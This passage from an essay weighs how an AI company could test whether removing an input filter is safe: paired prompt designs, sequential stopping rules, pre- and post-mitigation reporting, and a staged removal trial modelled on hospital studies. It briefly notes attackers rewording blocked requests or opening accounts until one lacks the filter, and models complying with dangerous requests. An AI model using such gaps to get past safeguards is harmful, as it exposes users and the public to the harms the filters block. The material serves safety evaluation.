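| The eight harmful prompts, passed through the filter | 8 | About $66,000 |
| Perfect information | | $68,000 |

The eight-prompt test avoids chance differences between two sets of prompts, but the team should also include some requests that the filter is known to block, as a positive control in case the filter is misconfigured and blocking nothing. The test also can't detect deterrence, or harm from users who reword a blocked request.

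### Getting more from each prompt

An input filter doesn't change the assistant's answer to a request that it lets through, so the team can send each prompt once with the filter off and separately record whether the filter would have blocked it. Showing that removal is safe then takes far fewer prompts. At a harm rate of 2%, about 1,500 prompts should produce 30 harmful outputs. If the filter would have blocked none of those 30, then by the rule of three it stops at most about a tenth of the harm, which is the break-even point. Comparing separate sets of prompts, one with the filter on and one with it off, would take about 61,000 prompts in each set.

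A mitigation that changes the model itself, such as additional training, can alter every answer, so the team has to run both versions and should still use the same prompts for each. Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026) point out in *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* that nobody needs to check prompts where both versions give the same final answer, because those prompts can't contribute to the difference between the versions. For the remaining prompts, an AI model judges the answers first and people check a selection, until the evidence shows that the update made the model better, worse or no different within a set tolerance.

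People can check mainly the prompts on which the AI judge is unsure, but Zhou and colleagues found that the standard version of this approach needed more human checks as the judge's accuracy rose from 93.3% to 99.9%. This version rarely checks answers about which the judge is confident, so it has to allow for a large undetected error among them. Their own method checks such answers more often and needed fewer checks overall. They tested it on whether models answered questions correctly. Harmful outputs are much rarer than wrong answers, so a safety team's savings could differ.

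The team can also reduce the number of new prompts it needs by pooling results from several tests, as researchers did with the trials of steroids before premature birth. One test with 400 prompts per arm has about 21% power to detect a halving of the harm rate, but six such tests pooled have about 81%. The team should compare the arms within each test and then combine the differences. If it added up the totals instead, a test with harder prompts, and more of them in the filtered arm than in the unfiltered arm, could make a good filter look harmful.

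### Stopping early

A team can also use fewer prompts by stopping as soon as the answer is clear, but only if it plans for this. If it checks for significance at five equally spaced points and stops the first time P falls below 0.05, a useless filter has about a 14% chance of producing a significant result, instead of 5%. One remedy, Pocock's method, is to use a stricter cut-off at every check, about 0.016 for five checks.

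Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues recommend Pocock's method for AI evaluation in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026). On a leaderboard of 206 models that work with images and text, they could cut the cost of testing by 80% if they accepted an uncertainty of 2.5 points either way. That is too imprecise for the filter, because the assistant's total harm rate is only 2%. A team can also stop for futility, when the results so far make a worthwhile difference unlikely.

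*Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference* (Holmes and Walker, 2026) shows how to convert an ordinary test into one that a team can stop at any time. After each new result, the team calculates the probability that the full-sized test would end up significant, assuming no effect in the remaining data. It stops once that probability is high enough.

*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper by Bukkapatnam and Karuturi for a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, applies the sequential probability ratio test to claims that a model can't do something dangerous. The test updates the likelihood ratio after every trial and stops when the ratio reaches an upper or lower limit. If the team accepts a 5% chance of each kind of error, the limits are about 19 to 1 for and against. When the capability is absent, the test needs up to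 40% fewer trials on average than a test of fixed size.

They also found that several widely cited evaluations reporting no dangerous capability were too small to support that claim at the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy statements. A company that tests for several capabilities at once needs even more trials. To show that a model succeeds less than 1% of the time, it needs 299 trials without a success. To make that claim about ten capabilities, with a 5% chance of being wrong about any of them, it needs about 528 for each.

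### Publishing results with and without mitigations

Outsiders can't judge what a safeguard contributes if they see only the results with it in place. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that companies should publish results both with and without safeguards. A model that complies with dangerous requests but knows too little to help may be safe to release, though the company needs better safeguards before its next model. A model that knows a great deal and reliably refuses may be safe only while the safeguards hold and nobody steals the model.

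When Bowen and colleagues wrote, companies rarely published test results both with and without safeguards. OpenAI had done so for its o1 model, while Google had reported on Gemini 1.5 only with safeguards and Anthropic had tested versions of Claude that seldom refused. Bowen and colleagues also ran a small comparison of OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o. Both models answered 70% to 75% of questions about dangerous chemistry correctly, so a report on knowledge alone would have made them look equally risky. But GPT-4o complied with about half of 39 dangerous requests, and o1 with no more than 15%.

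To publish both sets of results, a company may have to build a version of its model that never refuses, which would be dangerous if someone stole it. Comparing the results also measures all the safeguards together, so it can't show whether one filter is worth keeping. But if companies reported the number of prompts and harmful outputs for each safeguard, others could pool the results.

Regulators who require such tests have to decide how much testing is reasonable. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, start from the EU legal rule that a measure must be suitable for its purpose, be no more burdensome than an equally effective alternative, and not impose a burden that clearly outweighs its benefit. They suggest starting with cheap tests and moving on to demanding ones only if the results are unclear or worrying. For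 example, a model that can't exploit a software flaw when shown the faulty code is unlikely to find and exploit one unaided, so a realistic, expensive simulation may be unnecessary.

Mougan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a good way to weigh an evaluation's information against its burden. Calculating the value of information is one candidate when people can agree on the decision and the stakes, as they can for the input filter. This is much harder when they can't say how likely or how bad a disaster would be.

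### Removing a mitigation on trial

Some effects show up only when real users encounter a system without the mitigation. A team can look for these by removing the mitigation for some users for a limited time. Two Melbourne hospitals did this in 2014 and 2015 with weekend physiotherapy, social work and similar services, which many hospitals provide despite little evidence that they help patients on ordinary wards. The plan is in Haines, O'Brien and colleagues (2015), *Study protocol for two randomized controlled trials examining the effectiveness and safety*, and the results are in Haines, Bowles and colleagues (2017), *Impact of disinvestment from weekend allied health services*.

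The hospitals left out intensive care, emergency and children's wards, and withdrew the service from the other participating wards one at a time, in random order. The AI company could likewise choose accounts where a harmful output would do little damage, and switch off the filter for a random selection of them. It should not choose accounts that produce hardly any harmful outputs, because the trial would then be unlikely to detect an effect even if the filter works. If other safeguards might be hiding the filter's effect, the team should run the four-combination test first.

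Next, the team sets the margin and the stopping rule. The hospitals' researchers first proposed a margin of 0.8 standard deviations. Managers rejected it when they saw what it meant for patients. They settled on an increase of one day in the average stay, or two percentage points in readmissions, adverse events or unusually long stays. The researchers checked the figures every month, and an independent committee decided whether to continue.

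Suppose the company switches off the filter for three months for accounts that send 15% of its risky requests. That gives about 37,500 unfiltered requests to compare with 212,500 filtered ones. If the filter does nothing, the trial has about an 82% chance of showing that removal adds less than 0.2 percentage points to the harm rate, as long as requests from the same account are not too similar. If the filter halves the harm rate, the trial would allow 375 more harmful outputs, causing $37,500 of damage. But a monthly check would almost certainly reveal the problem after the first month, when the damage would be about $12,500.

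The team also needs an indicator that changes before serious harm occurs. The team can keep the filter running without letting it block anything, and count how many of the requests it would have blocked lead to harmful outputs. The indicator must track harm itself, unlike the extra heartbeats that encainide and flecainide suppressed. Running the filter this way saves no computing during the trial, but it keeps the filter up to date, so the company can resume blocking at once. The hospitals also allowed exceptions for individual patients. Staff could request the service for a patient who met criteria agreed in advance, and managers approved 14 such requests in each trial, mostly for patients who had fallen.

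Finally, the team sets a review date and decides what to do if the results are inconclusive by then. Otherwise a three-month trial can become permanent because nobody ends it.

In the first hospital trial, patients stayed an average of 1.3 days longer without the weekend service (95% confidence interval 0.9 to 1.8 days). That interval includes the one-day margin, so the researchers could not tell whether the loss was acceptable. The hospitals then brought back a redesigned service, ward by ward. This time patients stayed 1.6 days longer with the service than without it, and more of them had adverse events. The researchers had planned to pool the two trials but decided against it because the results conflicted.

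One explanation is that any change, whether removing a service or restoring it, disrupts a ward for a while. When the researchers left out the first month after each withdrawal, the increase in the average stay shrank from 1.3 days to 0.3, well inside the margin. They added that analysis only after reviewers suggested it, so it is weaker evidence than a planned one. The trials gave a fairly clear answer about the redesigned service but left it uncertain whether the original one was worth keeping. *Decommissioning care* (Sheikh, 2017), a commentary, is therefore too generous in saying that they gave a clear answer. The AI company should decide beforehand how long to let users settle, and run the trial long enough for them to change their behaviour.

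### "Only in research"

Medicine has a formal version of this compromise for new treatments. NICE can recommend that England's health service provide a treatment "only in research", which limits it to patients in a study. It can also approve a treatment for everyone while research continues. Claxton, Palmer and colleagues (2012) point out in *Informing a decision framework* that once a treatment has full approval, its manufacturer has little reason to pay for another trial, and doctors may think it unethical to withhold the treatment from a control group. It can therefore be right to restrict a treatment even when it looks worth its cost, if approval would prevent needed research.

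Their checklist also covers whether approval would commit money that nobody could recover, whether the uncertainty will resolve by itself over time, and whether the research is worth more than it costs. A trial removal applies the same idea in reverse by letting people go without a measure only as part of a study. A software filter is easier to study than most treatments because the company can keep it for most users and switch it off for a random few, so protecting people doesn't have to stop the research. The split that Manski recommends as diversification would produce the same kind of data.

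Claxton and colleagues report that NICE had no credible way to punish a manufacturer that failed to do the research it had promised, because taking an approved treatment away from patients for that reason would seem unethical. A company that keeps an unproven filter "until the next review" could have the same problem. The review date is more likely to be effective if a named person has to produce the evidence by then and has the budget to collect it. The review should happen sooner if a new model or a new kind of attack makes the old evidence out of date.

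### When a trial removal is the wrong test

A trial removal makes sense only if you can undo the damage, or at least stop it in time. If a filter guards against help with biological weapons, switching it back on won't take back an answer someone already received. Replaying old requests in private with the filter off is safer.

The trial is also a bad idea if the harm is too rare to appear in it. If one risky request in 100,000 led to a disaster without the filter, there would be a 69% chance of seeing no disasters in 37,500 unfiltered requests. The company would have taken the risk and learned almost nothing, and managers might remove the filter for everyone because nothing went wrong in three months.

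A third reason not to try removal is that opponents may notice the gap. As with partial filtering, attackers could keep opening accounts until they found one without the filter, then send most of their requests through it. The damage could therefore be far more than 15% of what full removal would cause. If attackers don't notice the gap during the trial, the result may be misleadingly good, because they would have much longer to find it after a permanent removal. Using paid testers on a private copy of the assistant would avoid exposing a gap to real attackers.
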